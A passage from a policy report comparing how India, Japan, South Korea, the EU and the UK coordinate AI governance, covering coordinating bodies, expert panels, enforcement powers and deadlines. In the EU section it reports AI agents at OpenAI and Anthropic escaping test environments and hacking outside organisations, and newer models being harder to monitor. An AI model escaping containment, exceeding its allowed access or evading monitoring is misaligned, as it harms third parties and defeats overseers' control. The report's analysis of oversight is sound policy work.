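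The Reserve Bank also acted on its own. In early June it gave banks and other institutions it supervises until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of gaps in their defences against cyber risks from the most advanced AI, according to Nadkarni. This was quick and sensible, and a coordinating group might only have slowed it down. But power companies and hospitals face similar attacks, and the AIGEG would have done well to start by asking their ministries to require the same assessments.

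On 29 April Aryan reported that unnamed officials expected the group to push for a unified legal framework, with regulatory sandboxes, covering every company that offers AI tools in India, including foreign ones. One official wanted these companies to answer for their tools and obey Indian law. The officials also expected the group to concentrate funding on a few uses in health care, agriculture and education, with measurable results within 12 to 18 months, and to consult on which jobs were at risk so that the government could plan retraining.

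The group was sixteen days old at that point. Its ten senior members had probably not met, studied the law and agreed on a new framework by then. The officials were more likely describing what MeitY already wanted the group to recommend. Their account also went beyond the order, which gives the AIGEG no money to distribute. The funding would have to come from the IndiaAI Mission or another programme.

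### The turn towards a law

The government's public position changed between April and October. On 19 December 2025 it had told the Rajya Sabha that India did not need a single law covering all sectors at that stage, according to EconoTimes. By July the IT minister had signalled that new legislation might be necessary. According to Nadkarni, Krishnan said on 9 July that the government would consult interested groups and begin drafting AI regulation.

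Prokerala reported that Vaishnaw wanted the consultation paper he promised on 8 October to focus on safety, which he called the most important point, and also to cover deepfakes, skills and the people AI might leave behind. Hindustan Times reported that the framework would still be techno-legal. This kept the white paper's central idea, but now as part of a plan for regulation.

Vaishnaw went further on 23 October at the NDTV World Summit in Delhi. He said AI's risks had crossed a threshold at which India should have a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). He named banking, insurance, finance, manufacturing and services as fast adopters, EconoTimes reported, but proposed no duties for any of them and did not explain what had changed his mind. He also urged the countries with leading AI industries to agree on common principles for evaluating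 the technology.

Hindustan Times reported that by 6 December the paper was about four weeks late, at a time of worldwide concern about AI and encryption. MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models. This is plausible, since a paper on safety could look outdated within weeks if it ignored a new kind of risk, but MeitY could give the same reason for further delays in the coming months. India still has no draft bill, and the government has not publicly committed to one general law, a narrower law on the most capable models, or amendments to existing statutes.

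It is difficult to say how much the AIGEG and the TPEC contributed to this change. One of the group's formal tasks is to study whether the law needs amending, and the officials correctly predicted the general direction of the change in April. The people involved also overlap. Vaishnaw chairs the AIGEG, and Krishnan convenes it and chairs the TPEC. In September, a month before the minister's announcement, Ravindran, another TPEC member, publicly called for independent checks on AI systems.

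But these people would have been influential without either body. Vaishnaw and Krishnan run the ministry that is writing the paper, and Ravindran was advising it before the TPEC existed. In October the minister said that he would "request the department" to produce the paper, and the published reports don't mention a recommendation from the AIGEG. MeitY most likely changed its own policy, perhaps after informal discussion with members of the group. If the AIGEG had led the change, the ministry would probably have said so, since agreement across several departments would have made the case for a law much stronger.

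The TPEC's terms require it to keep the group informed about "new and emerging capabilities of AI", the same developments that MeitY gave as its reason for delaying the paper. The ministry may have acted on a warning from the committee, or the committee may equally have had nothing to do with the delay. Nobody outside the ministry can tell, because no advice from the committee, or even a list of its meetings, has been published.

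## Japan and South Korea: coordination led by the head of government

The prime minister chairs Japan's coordinating body for AI, and the president chairs South Korea's. Both bodies are based on acts of parliament, whereas MeitY's drafting committee proposed an AIGG with no statute and an adviser as its chair. Japan's law has no penalties, while South Korea's allows the science ministry to fine companies.

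### Japan's headquarters

Japan's upper house passed the AI promotion law on 28 May 2025, according to The Japan News' *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025). The law is mainly about growth. The Cabinet Office explained in a one-page outline that Japan lagged behind in developing and using AI, and that many citizens were worried about it.

Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025) creates an Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters under the Cabinet. The prime minister chairs it, and the deputies are the chief cabinet secretary, who helps the prime minister coordinate the ministries, and a minister for AI strategy. All the other cabinet ministers are members, so finance and labour, which the Indian committee left off its list, automatically have seats. Because the headquarters and the cabinet have essentially the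 same members, the cabinet's approval of the headquarters' proposals is a weak check, but no minister can later claim not to have known about them.

The headquarters must draft a national AI plan, promote its implementation and carry out "overall coordination" of policy. The prime minister must take the draft to the cabinet for a decision and then publish the plan without delay. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister on matters that cross ministries, is its secretariat.

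The law does not mention an expert panel. The headquarters created one by its own decision on 12 September 2025, along with a council of the relevant ministries, and could abolish either in the same way. Under *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), the government will hear expert opinions "as needed" and consult the panel when it revises the plan. The panel is therefore no more secure in law than India's TPEC.

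The headquarters can ask any relevant ministry, local government or public corporation for documents, opinions and explanations. It can also ask private companies for help if it finds this "particularly necessary". The law does not specify a consequence for refusing. A ministry would find it more awkward to refuse than a company would, because its own minister sits on the headquarters and the prime minister chairs it.

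### Compliance without fines

Under Article 7 of the Japanese law, companies that develop or use AI "must cooperate" with the government's measures, but they face no penalty for refusing. Article 16 requires the government to study cases where the misuse of AI has infringed people's rights, and to give guidance and advice based on what it finds.

If a chatbot made sexualised images of women in Japan, as Grok did of women in India, the Cabinet Office could collect the cases, work out how users had got around the safeguards and advise the developer on what to change. If the developer ignored the advice, the AI law would provide no further remedy, and the police or a ministry would have to find another statute that applied. In India, MeitY could at least threaten X with the loss of its liability shield.

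Japan's government has some influence as a customer. About 180,000 of its employees can use its own AI service, GENAI, and the Cabinet Office hopes that careful purchasing will make AI in Japan more trustworthy. It also plans to build controls and standards into the design of AI systems, which is close to India's techno-legal approach. People harmed by AI are to get better public advice services, and companies are to set up their own complaint procedures.

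An obvious objection to voluntary compliance is that it works worst on the companies that most need supervision. The government partly accepts this, and in the second plan it promised to keep reviewing the AI law because highly capable models make the risks more complex and serious. The governing Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) instead proposed moving the debate from "More or Less Regulation" to "Designing Trust". That slogan doesn't explain what the government should do about a developer that refuses to cooperate.

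### From Japan's plan to the ministries' work

The growth of Japan's AI Safety Institute shows how the plan is supposed to work. Shigeru Ishiba, then prime minister, led the first meeting of the headquarters on 12 September 2025, where ministers discussed a draft outline of the national plan (Sakamaki, *Japan launches debate on AI Basic Plan under new AI Act*, 2025). By December the draft included doubling the institute's staff (Asia News Network, *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*, 2025). The cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December under a new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan govt adopts 1st basic plan on AI*, 2025).

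The headquarters then had a draft of a second plan by 19 June 2026, and the cabinet approved the final version on 14 July. The government reported that it had strengthened the institute, but wanted the institute to recruit more technical specialists and improve its facilities for testing models. The plan assigns the Cabinet Office to lead this work with the communications and industry ministries. They must also find a way to get the institute's test results used in other ministries' rules and guidelines. India's Guidelines have no equivalent of this last requirement.

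Naming a lead is especially useful when a problem affects many sectors. One measure in the second plan deals with models that find software flaws, which were the danger in the third Indian case. It involves twelve government bodies, from the police to the health ministry, with the Cabinet Secretariat in charge. They are to use advanced AI to look for weaknesses in the government's own systems and warn operators of critical infrastructure. They are to start with fields such as finance and extend what works to others. In India, the finance and IT ministers had to improvise much of this in April 2026.

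The plan also has weaknesses. Its governance measures have a lead but no deadline. The headquarters will collect information on incidents and technical trends, but will then only "encourage" ministries to review their own rules voluntarily, even though a prime minister could demand more.

By late 2026, Japan's headquarters had produced two national plans and a set of guidelines, adopted on 19 December 2025, on the appropriate development and use of AI. The law's effect on its main purpose is harder to judge. The Cabinet Office admitted in July that Japan's gap with other growing countries in AI use and private investment had widened by 2025, but the law was too new to be responsible for much of this.

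### South Korea's council

South Korea's body is the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, also known in English as the National AI Strategy Committee. A smaller committee had existed since September 2024. The AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed on 26 December 2024 after merging 19 bills, gave it a legal basis, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

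Lee Jae Myung promised in his presidential campaign to lead AI governance himself, and once in office he replaced the committee with a larger one, according to the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim's note *‘AI Control Tower’: Formation of the National AI Strategy Committee Gets Under Way* (2025). He did so by a decree of 4 September 2025, which ended the terms of all existing members, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential Decree No. 35735 establishing National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee* (2025). Parliament wrote the reorganisation into the act at the end of that year, according to Yoo's *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved* (2025). The act took effect on 22 January 2026.

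The council has up to 50 members, compared with 45 before. The president chairs it, and one of its three vice-chairs is a full-time appointee from outside the government. Lee's decree added the ministers of defence, health, environment, labour and small business. The original act reserved a majority of seats for the private sector, according to Shin & Kim. The Indian proposal, by contrast, kept outside experts off the AIGG.

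Giving companies a vote on AI policy risks conflicts of interest. Ha Jung-woo, the full-time vice-chair since August 2026, used to run an AI research centre at Naver Cloud, part of a large Korean internet company. The act has an article on when a member must withdraw, or when others can challenge a member's participation (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). MeitY's order creating the TPEC gives three seats to industry associations but has no such rule.

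The council debates and votes on national AI strategy, research and investment, infrastructure and regulatory reform. The 2025 decree also empowered it to coordinate ministries' policies and projects and check whether the ministries carry them out. The decree gave the council a support team, which took over the earlier committee's staff and budget. Each ministry has an AI officer of vice-ministerial rank. These officers meet under the president's chief secretary for AI and monitor each ministry's progress, according to Asia Business Daily's *National AI Strategy Committee Ramps Up Activities*. India's AIGEG has no comparable group of officials below its members.

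### Fines, and the wait before them

The council sets policy, and the Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the act. The ministry can investigate companies and order them to correct violations. According to *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley, companies can be fined for disobeying such an order, refusing an inspection or failing to appoint a representative in South Korea when the act requires one.

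The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, which could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in one of the areas the act lists. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, includes medical devices, drinking water, recruitment and loan assessments among them. The biased lending model in the first Indian case would probably qualify. A Korean lender would have responsibilities under the act for that model, and a further article covers assessing its impact. If the lender did nothing, the ministry could investigate, order a correction and eventually fine it. In India, the rejected applicants would have to rely on the Reserve Bank's guidance to banks.

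The last of these steps is not yet in place. The Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least one year before it imposes administrative fines, and said it would help companies comply in the meantime. If the year began when the act took effect, the ministry could not impose fines before 22 January 2027.

The delay was partly a response to critics. Asia Business Daily's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"* reported that 65 experts had united to seek amendments, and that companies found terms such as "high-impact AI" too vague to follow. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*, the ministry answered with "minimum necessary regulation" and a period of guidance before fines. Parliament left the disputed rules and penalties unchanged when it amended the act in December 2025.

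The critics have a point about the threshold. The list of areas is fairly specific, but a company can't easily tell when an effect on someone's rights becomes "significant". A grace period gives the ministry time to explain this with examples, but it also means that nobody has yet tested whether the fines work.

### From expert advice to a ministry's deadline

The council began work on a national plan on 8 September 2025. Over the next three months, its eight subcommittees and six task forces held about 100 meetings, and its members held an overnight debate. The ministries' AI officers discussed the draft, which was ready in November. The council then presented it to 330 organisations and invited public comments. The resulting *Korea AI Action Plan* (2026), published in February 2026, is the government's official AI plan for 2026 to 2028.

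The plan has 99 tasks and 326 recommendations, each with a responsible ministry and a deadline. The science ministry leads on 121 of the recommendations and the education ministry on 32. The council assigned itself nine. The council wanted 81 recommendations completed by the end of March 2026 and another 185 by the end of that year.

One group of recommendations concerns hacking. The council found that companies report only some of the attacks on them, mainly because they fear bad publicity and fines of up to 100 billion won. It proposed a system that lets well-meaning hackers look for weaknesses legally, report them and publish them once the company has had time to fix them. The plan divides the work into steps:

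- By March 2026, the council itself would write a roadmap for public bodies and companies.
- By December, the science ministry and the National Intelligence Service would run a pilot, write guidelines and choose an organisation to manage the system.
- Several ministries would also work out incentives by December, such as lower fines after an incident for companies that take part.
- In 2027, the science ministry and the intelligence service would seek changes to the law, with help from the justice ministry and others.

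MeitY's committee also wanted organisations to report without fear of penalties, but it didn't ask any regulator to promise this by a set date. The Korean plan is more practical because an official who misses a deadline has to explain why.

Having the president as chair was evidently not enough to prevent fragmentation. In the same plan, the council complained that four separate bodies supervise data policy or settle data disputes, which confuses the people who have to follow their rules. It gave itself until June 2026 to design a better structure and told ministries to send the necessary bills to parliament by the end of the year.

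### What the council had produced by late 2026

At an event marking the council's first anniversary in September 2026, Ha described the first year as a time of laying foundations and said the next task was policies that people could feel in their daily lives, such as faster handling of complaints and taxes (Park, 2026, *National AI Strategy Committee's Second Term*). Ha was in effect acknowledging that most of the council's output so far had been plans.

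At its third full meeting, on 6 November, the council approved a framework for AI legislation, seven task forces and a scheme for sharing government data, according to *AI Legislation to Put Amending Existing Laws First* (Kim, 2026). The data scheme, which the interior ministry had been testing since September, already connected 848 public institutions. Each task force has a specific target. By June 2027, one must find ten ways to prepare the national plan for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Another must develop a method for checking AI security by March.

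The legislative framework is the most relevant of these decisions to India. Korean legislators had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous four-year parliament. The council decided that ministries should normally amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law before proposing a new one. Defence and national security are exceptions because the act does not cover them. The council will help ministries apply these principles and check whether they do. So even with a general AI law, South Korea expects to do much of its regulating through older statutes, as India does.

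The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that the council should keep its power over strategy and funding but lose its power to dictate regulatory changes. It thinks rules for medical or financial AI should come from the ministries that understand those risks. Ha argues that central direction is needed to give companies predictable rules and reassure the public, according to Jo (2026), in *Vice-Chair Ha Jung-woo on Consistent AI Legislation*. The November framework seems a reasonable compromise, since ministries still draft their own laws but have to follow common principles. It will be a poor one if the council starts to overrule specialists on technical details.

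### The rank of the chair

A Japanese prime minister or a Korean president can settle a dispute between ministries directly, which neither the PSA nor India's IT minister could do.

A head of government has little time for this coordination, however. Ha, not the president, ran the Korean council's November meeting, only the third full meeting in about fourteen months. Ha's post has the rank of minister (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*), so in practice the person chairing the council may be no more senior than India's IT minister. The arrangement also depends heavily on a few appointments. In August 2026, Lee had to fill two vacant AI policy posts (MLex, 2026, *South Korean president fills two vacant AI policy posts, creates third*).

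Even so, Ha has an advantage over India's IT minister, because he speaks for the president and does not run a ministry with programmes to defend. On taking office, he called for a review of whether the government's project to build national foundation models "remains viable". For a similar review in India, the IT minister would have to question a mission that his own ministry runs.

### Duties written into law

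The AIGEG has no deadline for its roadmap and no duty to publish it. Japanese law requires the prime minister to take a plan to the cabinet and publish it. The cabinet approved the second plan about ten months after the headquarters' first meeting. South Korea's act also provides for a national plan, which the council finished in about five months.

The law is probably only part of the explanation. Both leaders also wanted to be seen acting on AI. A less interested prime minister could satisfy the Japanese law with a vague plan every few years, because the yearly revision comes from the plan itself, not the law. The law also has no penalty for a ministry that ignores it.

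India could copy the useful part without legislation if MeitY amended its order to require the AIGEG to publish an annual plan listing a ministry and a date for each measure. However, a later minister could remove that requirement unless it were set in statute.

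## The European Union: coordination tied to enforcement

The European Union has no president or prime minister who can settle disputes among its 27 national governments, so it relies on a law, the AI Act. The Act, in force since August 2024, sets rules for companies, assigns each part of supervision to a specific body, and imposes fines for violations.

### Who supervises what

The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises general-purpose models. Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the Commission exclusive powers over the providers of these models and requires it to entrust their supervision to the Office. A company that develops a large model therefore has one supervisor for it instead of a separate one in each of the 27 member states.

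National authorities police most uses of AI, from hospital software to recruitment tools. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main exceptions. The AI Office is responsible for a system if its provider also developed the underlying model, or if it is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible for AI in EU institutions.

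X is a very large platform under EU law, so a case like Grok's would go to the AI Office. The Office would also have a more suitable rule than the liability shield that MeitY relied on in January. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general image tools if such images are foreseeable and the provider has not taken adequate steps to prevent them.

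The AI Board brings the member states together, which makes it the closest European equivalent of India's coordinating group. According to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), members met on 18 November to compare their experience of appointing supervisors and dealing with banned practices. They also endorsed a new rule for electing the Board's chair to a two-year term. Ireland chaired this meeting because it held the presidency of the EU Council, which rotates every six months.

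An advisory forum represents companies, civil society and universities. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity have permanent roles in it (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). In November the forum elected one co-chair from a digital rights organisation and one from a Portuguese AI company (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Because companies can represent their interests in the forum, the EU could keep them off its panel of scientific experts. In India, the TPEC has to provide both expert advice and a forum for these interests.

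### The scientific panel

The panel is the nearest counterpart to the TPEC, though with 60 members it is ten times as large. The Commission advertised the posts in June 2025 (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025) and appointed the members a year later. They serve for two years and can be reappointed.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires it to choose the panel's members through a public call with stated criteria. The Commission should appoint at least one and at most three nationals of each member state, and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if enough qualified people apply. Nationals of these countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists eleven members from elsewhere, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh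 of Ireland. Most members work in universities, and the panel's expertise includes testing what models can do, cyberattacks and measuring computing power.

National quotas could exclude a better candidate whose country already has three members. They probably also make it easier for 27 governments to accept the panel's advice.

The rules on independence are much stricter than anything in MeitY's order for the TPEC:

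- Members serve in a personal capacity and cannot send a substitute.
- During their term, they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.
- They must declare any interest that others might reasonably think compromises them, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and update the declaration when things change.
- The Commission publishes their names, CVs and declarations. It also publishes the panel's opinions, except where that would reveal business secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests.

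The ban on working for a provider covers only the term of office, so someone could leave an AI company and join the panel a month later. The panel is less independent of the Commission than of companies. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre run its secretariat, and the Commission decides who carries out each task. In August the AI Office named Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as its lead scientific adviser, and in November the Commission still listed him as a panel member. This overlap seems harmless when the panel is helping the Office, but awkward if the panel wants to point out something the Office has missed.

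### What happens after an alert

The panel's most distinctive power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel can use it to report a possible systemic risk at EU level. Systemic risks are dangers of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons or AI acting outside human control. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative. Under the 2025 regulation, it then goes through these steps:

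1. A majority of the members, at least 31 if all 60 seats are filled, must vote for the alert.
2. The panel sends it to the AI Office through a secure channel, with reasons.
3. The Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only when the alert is complete.
4. If the Office decides against any measure, it closes the alert. If it wants to act, it must first inform the AI Board.
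5. Three panel members then advise the Commission on the measure.

Suppose several members suspect that a new model can write working attacks on power-grid software. If a third of the panel agrees, the member in charge of the task can ask the AI Office to have the Commission demand documents from the developer. The Office has two weeks to answer that request too, and must give reasons if it refuses. If the documents confirm the suspicion, the panel can vote on an alert.

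The regulation does not require the Office to give reasons for closing an alert, although that is the more important decision. The required majority is also hard to reach for experts who have other jobs. The Commission pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so a member who spends a month preparing an alert may not be paid for it.

Even so, the panel can force the AI Office to make a decision within a fixed time, whereas nobody has to reply when the TPEC briefs India's coordinating group. By early December 2026, the panel did not appear to have issued an alert, but it had influenced enforcement by suggesting questions for the Office to ask companies.

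### Powers to test, restrict and fine

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Its powers are meant to escalate. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission first demands documents, and can fine a company that fails to respond or gives misleading answers. It can then evaluate the model, and finally restrict it or remove it from the market.

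The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the procedure for evaluations. The Commission can demand the model's source code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and as much access as the company gives its own staff. It can make the company switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the evaluators are testing. It can appoint outside experts, including members of the scientific panel without a further selection procedure. For this work, it must consider any contracts the expert had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, which partly closes the gap in the panel's own rules.

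India's AISI has none of these rights.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. In an emergency, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement, the Commission can order a company to keep a model off the European market before opening a case.

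Such an order could delay the release of the flaw-finding model in the third Indian case, but it would do little against attackers outside the EU. The Commission would also need evidence that the developer had broken the Act. Until August 2027, the enforcement powers do not cover models that were on the market before August 2025, PPC Land reported.

### The first four months

The Commission has so far used only the first of these powers. In late August it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) describes this as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act.

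In the more serious cases, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments during the summer. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Anthropic's model Claude attacked three other organisations. The Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

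The scientific panel held a special meeting about the incidents on 9 October, and its members then contributed to the Commission's formal questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the Commission asked the companies about every model escape, any effect on the EU and the changes they had made since. According to Uuk's newsletter, the Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor.

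Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had announced no formal case, evaluation, restriction or fine under these powers.

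The Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and both escapes happened during testing. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called the existing rules perfectly adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Lawyers disputed the Act's reach a week later, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

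If the exemption applies, the AI Office might have no case over a model that has already hacked outsiders, because the company was only testing it. If it does not, the Office will be supervising laboratory work that legislators apparently meant to leave alone. A formal investigation would at least start to settle whether the exemption applies, which is a good reason to open one.

### A later timetable

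Enforcement started on time for general-purpose models, banned practices and transparency rules, such as the duty to label deepfakes. The most detailed duties, those for "high-risk" systems, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. But less than a month before that date, the EU's legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

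The European Parliament and Council said the main reasons were that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late, and so were the national authorities. They also gave providers of generative AI already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output.

If a European bank had in late 2026 used the biased lending model from the first Indian case, the Act's high-risk duties would not yet have protected the rejected applicants. Those applicants would have had to rely on older laws against discrimination and misuse of data, much as Indian applicants would.

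### Late authorities and overlapping laws

The postponement did not solve the staffing problem. When enforcement began in August, the Commission still had to remind member states to designate their authorities and give them enough resources. Its own resources are also limited. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. The July amendments require the Commission to give the Office enough permanent experts, but set no number. By October, the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

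In November three campaign groups, backed by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, argued in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to check those claims, for instance on computing power and test results. This is a fair concern. The right to inspect a model's weights is of little use without people who know what to look for, and a case against a large AI company could occupy much of a 36-person unit.

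The Act also overlaps with other laws. A recruitment tool that processes personal data comes under both the AI Act and data protection law, often with a different authority for each. An authority that protects fundamental rights has to request the documents the Act requires through the market supervisor, but may still use its own powers to question the company directly. The company could therefore receive much the same questions twice.

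Legislators moved AI in machinery out of most of the Act and into the existing machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements. The Commission has until August 2027 to identify duties it can relax for certain other products because product law already gives the same protection. Until then, manufacturers will not know exactly which rules they have to follow.

The overlap also exists within the Commission, which enforces both the AI Act and the EU's law on online platforms. Officials need the company's consent to use information from a case under one law in a case under the other. This protects companies' rights, but it could leave one team asking for evidence that another already has.

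The EU coordinates national authorities under a shared law with penalties, while India's proposed group would coordinate regulators that each keep their own laws. When members of the EU's AI Board agree on what a rule means, national authorities can all apply that rule and fine companies that break it. Each Indian regulator would still need a power in its own statute to act on what the group agreed, and some would have none.

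A common law can also settle conflicts between regulators in advance. In the July amendments, for example, the EU's legislators dealt with the conflict between bias testing and data minimisation by setting a rule that binds both banks and their supervisors. A bank may use data on ethnic origin to detect and correct bias if no other data would do, but it must restrict access, record its reasons and delete the data afterwards. The AIGG could only encourage Indian regulators to agree on how to resolve the same conflict.

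The disadvantage of the EU's approach is that it is slower. The Reserve Bank of India issued its guidance on risky models on 3 December 2026, a year before the AI Act's duties for credit scoring are due to begin.

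## The United Kingdom and the United States: coordination within the executive

Neither Britain nor the United States has a general AI law like the EU's. Both governments coordinate AI policy mostly through arrangements that a prime minister or president can change without the legislature's approval. Britain's model is closer to India's, because existing regulators apply existing laws and central government officials try to keep the regulators consistent.

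### Britain's plan of 2023

The UK's Conservative government under Rishi Sunak set out this model in March 2023 in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which gave regulators five principles: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and get redress. Each regulator would decide what the principles meant in its own field. The financial regulator, for example, would decide what counted as fair treatment of a loan applicant.

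Ministers chose not to put the principles into law at first because they thought rigid requirements could hold back innovation. They expected to legally require regulators to "have due regard" to the principles later, unless monitoring showed that the voluntary version worked. Unlike India's drafting committee, the British government tied the decision to an evaluation, but neither set a deadline or threshold.

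Central government was to do the monitoring. In 2022 the government had proposed only a small coordination layer, but many respondents to its consultation said regulators would need more help. The 2023 plan therefore listed several central functions: checking whether the framework worked, assessing risks across the economy, looking for gaps, supporting trials of new products, advising businesses and the public, and keeping British rules compatible with foreign ones. Officials within government would carry out these functions, and ministers ruled out a new AI regulator.

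This is close to the functions that India's committee gave the AIGG. The British version was more practical in one respect, because it relied on a team of officials rather than occasional meetings of department heads. In February 2024 the government said it was building that team in the science department. It also gave regulators £10 million to develop their expertise and asked the main ones to publish their approach to AI by the end of April.

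Much of the plan has not survived. Sunak lost power in July 2024 without introducing the legal duty. His Labour successors kept existing regulators in charge of most uses of AI and promised a separate law for the most powerful models.

By September 2026, parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of both houses, thought the result was "patchy and confused". Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) says that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI". Computer Weekly, reporting on one of the committee's hearings that February, counted at least 13 regulators with a role in AI and concluded that they needed more money and closer cooperation.

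Three years is a fair trial for a central team. If one had been coordinating regulators effectively, the committee would presumably have noticed.

### Regulators that coordinate themselves

The committee's remark is slightly harsh on the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which four regulators run themselves. The competition authority, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, founded the forum in June 2020. The Financial Conduct Authority joined as a full member in April 2021.

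No statute governs the forum. Under the DRCF's *Terms of Reference* (2022), the four chief executives meet quarterly, and one of them chairs the forum for a year. They must agree unanimously on strategy, budget and the yearly workplan. Even a unanimous decision does not bind members, and a member can leave with a few months' notice.

The forum therefore has no more power over regulators than India's AIGG would have had. It does have several things that the Indian committee never asked for on the AIGG's behalf:

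- a full-time chief executive and a small core team, with specialists whom the four regulators lend for particular projects;
- a budget, which the members normally split equally;
- a duty under its own rules to publish a workplan by the end of April each year, together with a report on what it did in the year before.

Much of the DRCF's output is research. According to its *Annual Reports*, it published a paper in 2025/26 on the future of AI agents and another on what people had told it about adopting AI. For 2026/27, it planned a study of consumers' attitudes to AI risks, a review of the measures regulators have for managing those risks, and a Research Lab to coordinate its members' research (DRCF, 2026). These projects are useful, but they do not require a regulator to give anything up.

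The DRCF would be most useful in a case like the biased lending model in India, where testing for bias conflicts with collecting as little data as possible. Britain's finance and data protection regulators already belong to the forum and share staff on its projects, so they could draft a joint answer without waiting for a minister to call a meeting. But the case also involves discrimination, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission is not a member. The forum holds quarterly roundtables with outside regulators and invites them into some projects, but this gives the commission less influence than membership would.

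### Thirty applications and a missed target

The forum also tried to advise companies directly, and the results show that even four willing regulators find it hard to produce one answer. It ran the AI and Digital Hub for a year from April 2024. An innovator whose product fell under at least two of the regulators could submit a question and receive a free joint reply, which was informal and non-binding.

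One regulator led the drafting of each reply, and every regulator involved had to approve the text. Directors from all four regulators sat on a board that met every two weeks to settle problems. According to the DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025), the target was eight weeks from start to finish. Accepted applicants waited between 93 and 169 days, so even the quickest reply was about five weeks late.

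The forum gave several reasons. Applicants often did not know enough about the law to ask a clear question, and some of the regulators' policies were still changing. The regulators also had different procedures for approving advice and different attitudes to risk. They approved advice faster once they began sharing early drafts with each other.

Demand was also low. The hub received 30 applications, fully answered nine and partly helped with another eleven. It cost £1.27 million including set-up, or about £63,000 for each applicant it helped. That figure is somewhat unfair, because the total includes marketing and an evaluation, and the forum also published eight anonymous case studies that other companies could use.

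The consultancy that the forum hired as evaluator was more positive. It found that innovators understood their obligations better and that regulators had gained confidence in one another. One company made Britain a priority market after receiving advice. The evaluation relied on interviews, documents and feedback. The forum's account does not compare the companies with similar ones that received no help, so the evidence of benefit is weaker than the evidence of delay.

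The consultants recommended continuing the hub on a slightly larger scale, with separate treatment for simple and complex questions, but the forum replaced it with a series of themed events and advice. This seems sensible, since a webinar on AI in lending can reach a hundred companies for much less than the cost of a hundred individual replies.

The hub was a partial success, and the reasons for its delays should concern India. It was delayed even though the British regulators had volunteered, had dedicated staff and were giving non-binding advice. The AIGEG would need similar agreement from regulators that have no seat on it, and on definitions that could affect how they enforce the law.

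### The AI Security Institute as adviser

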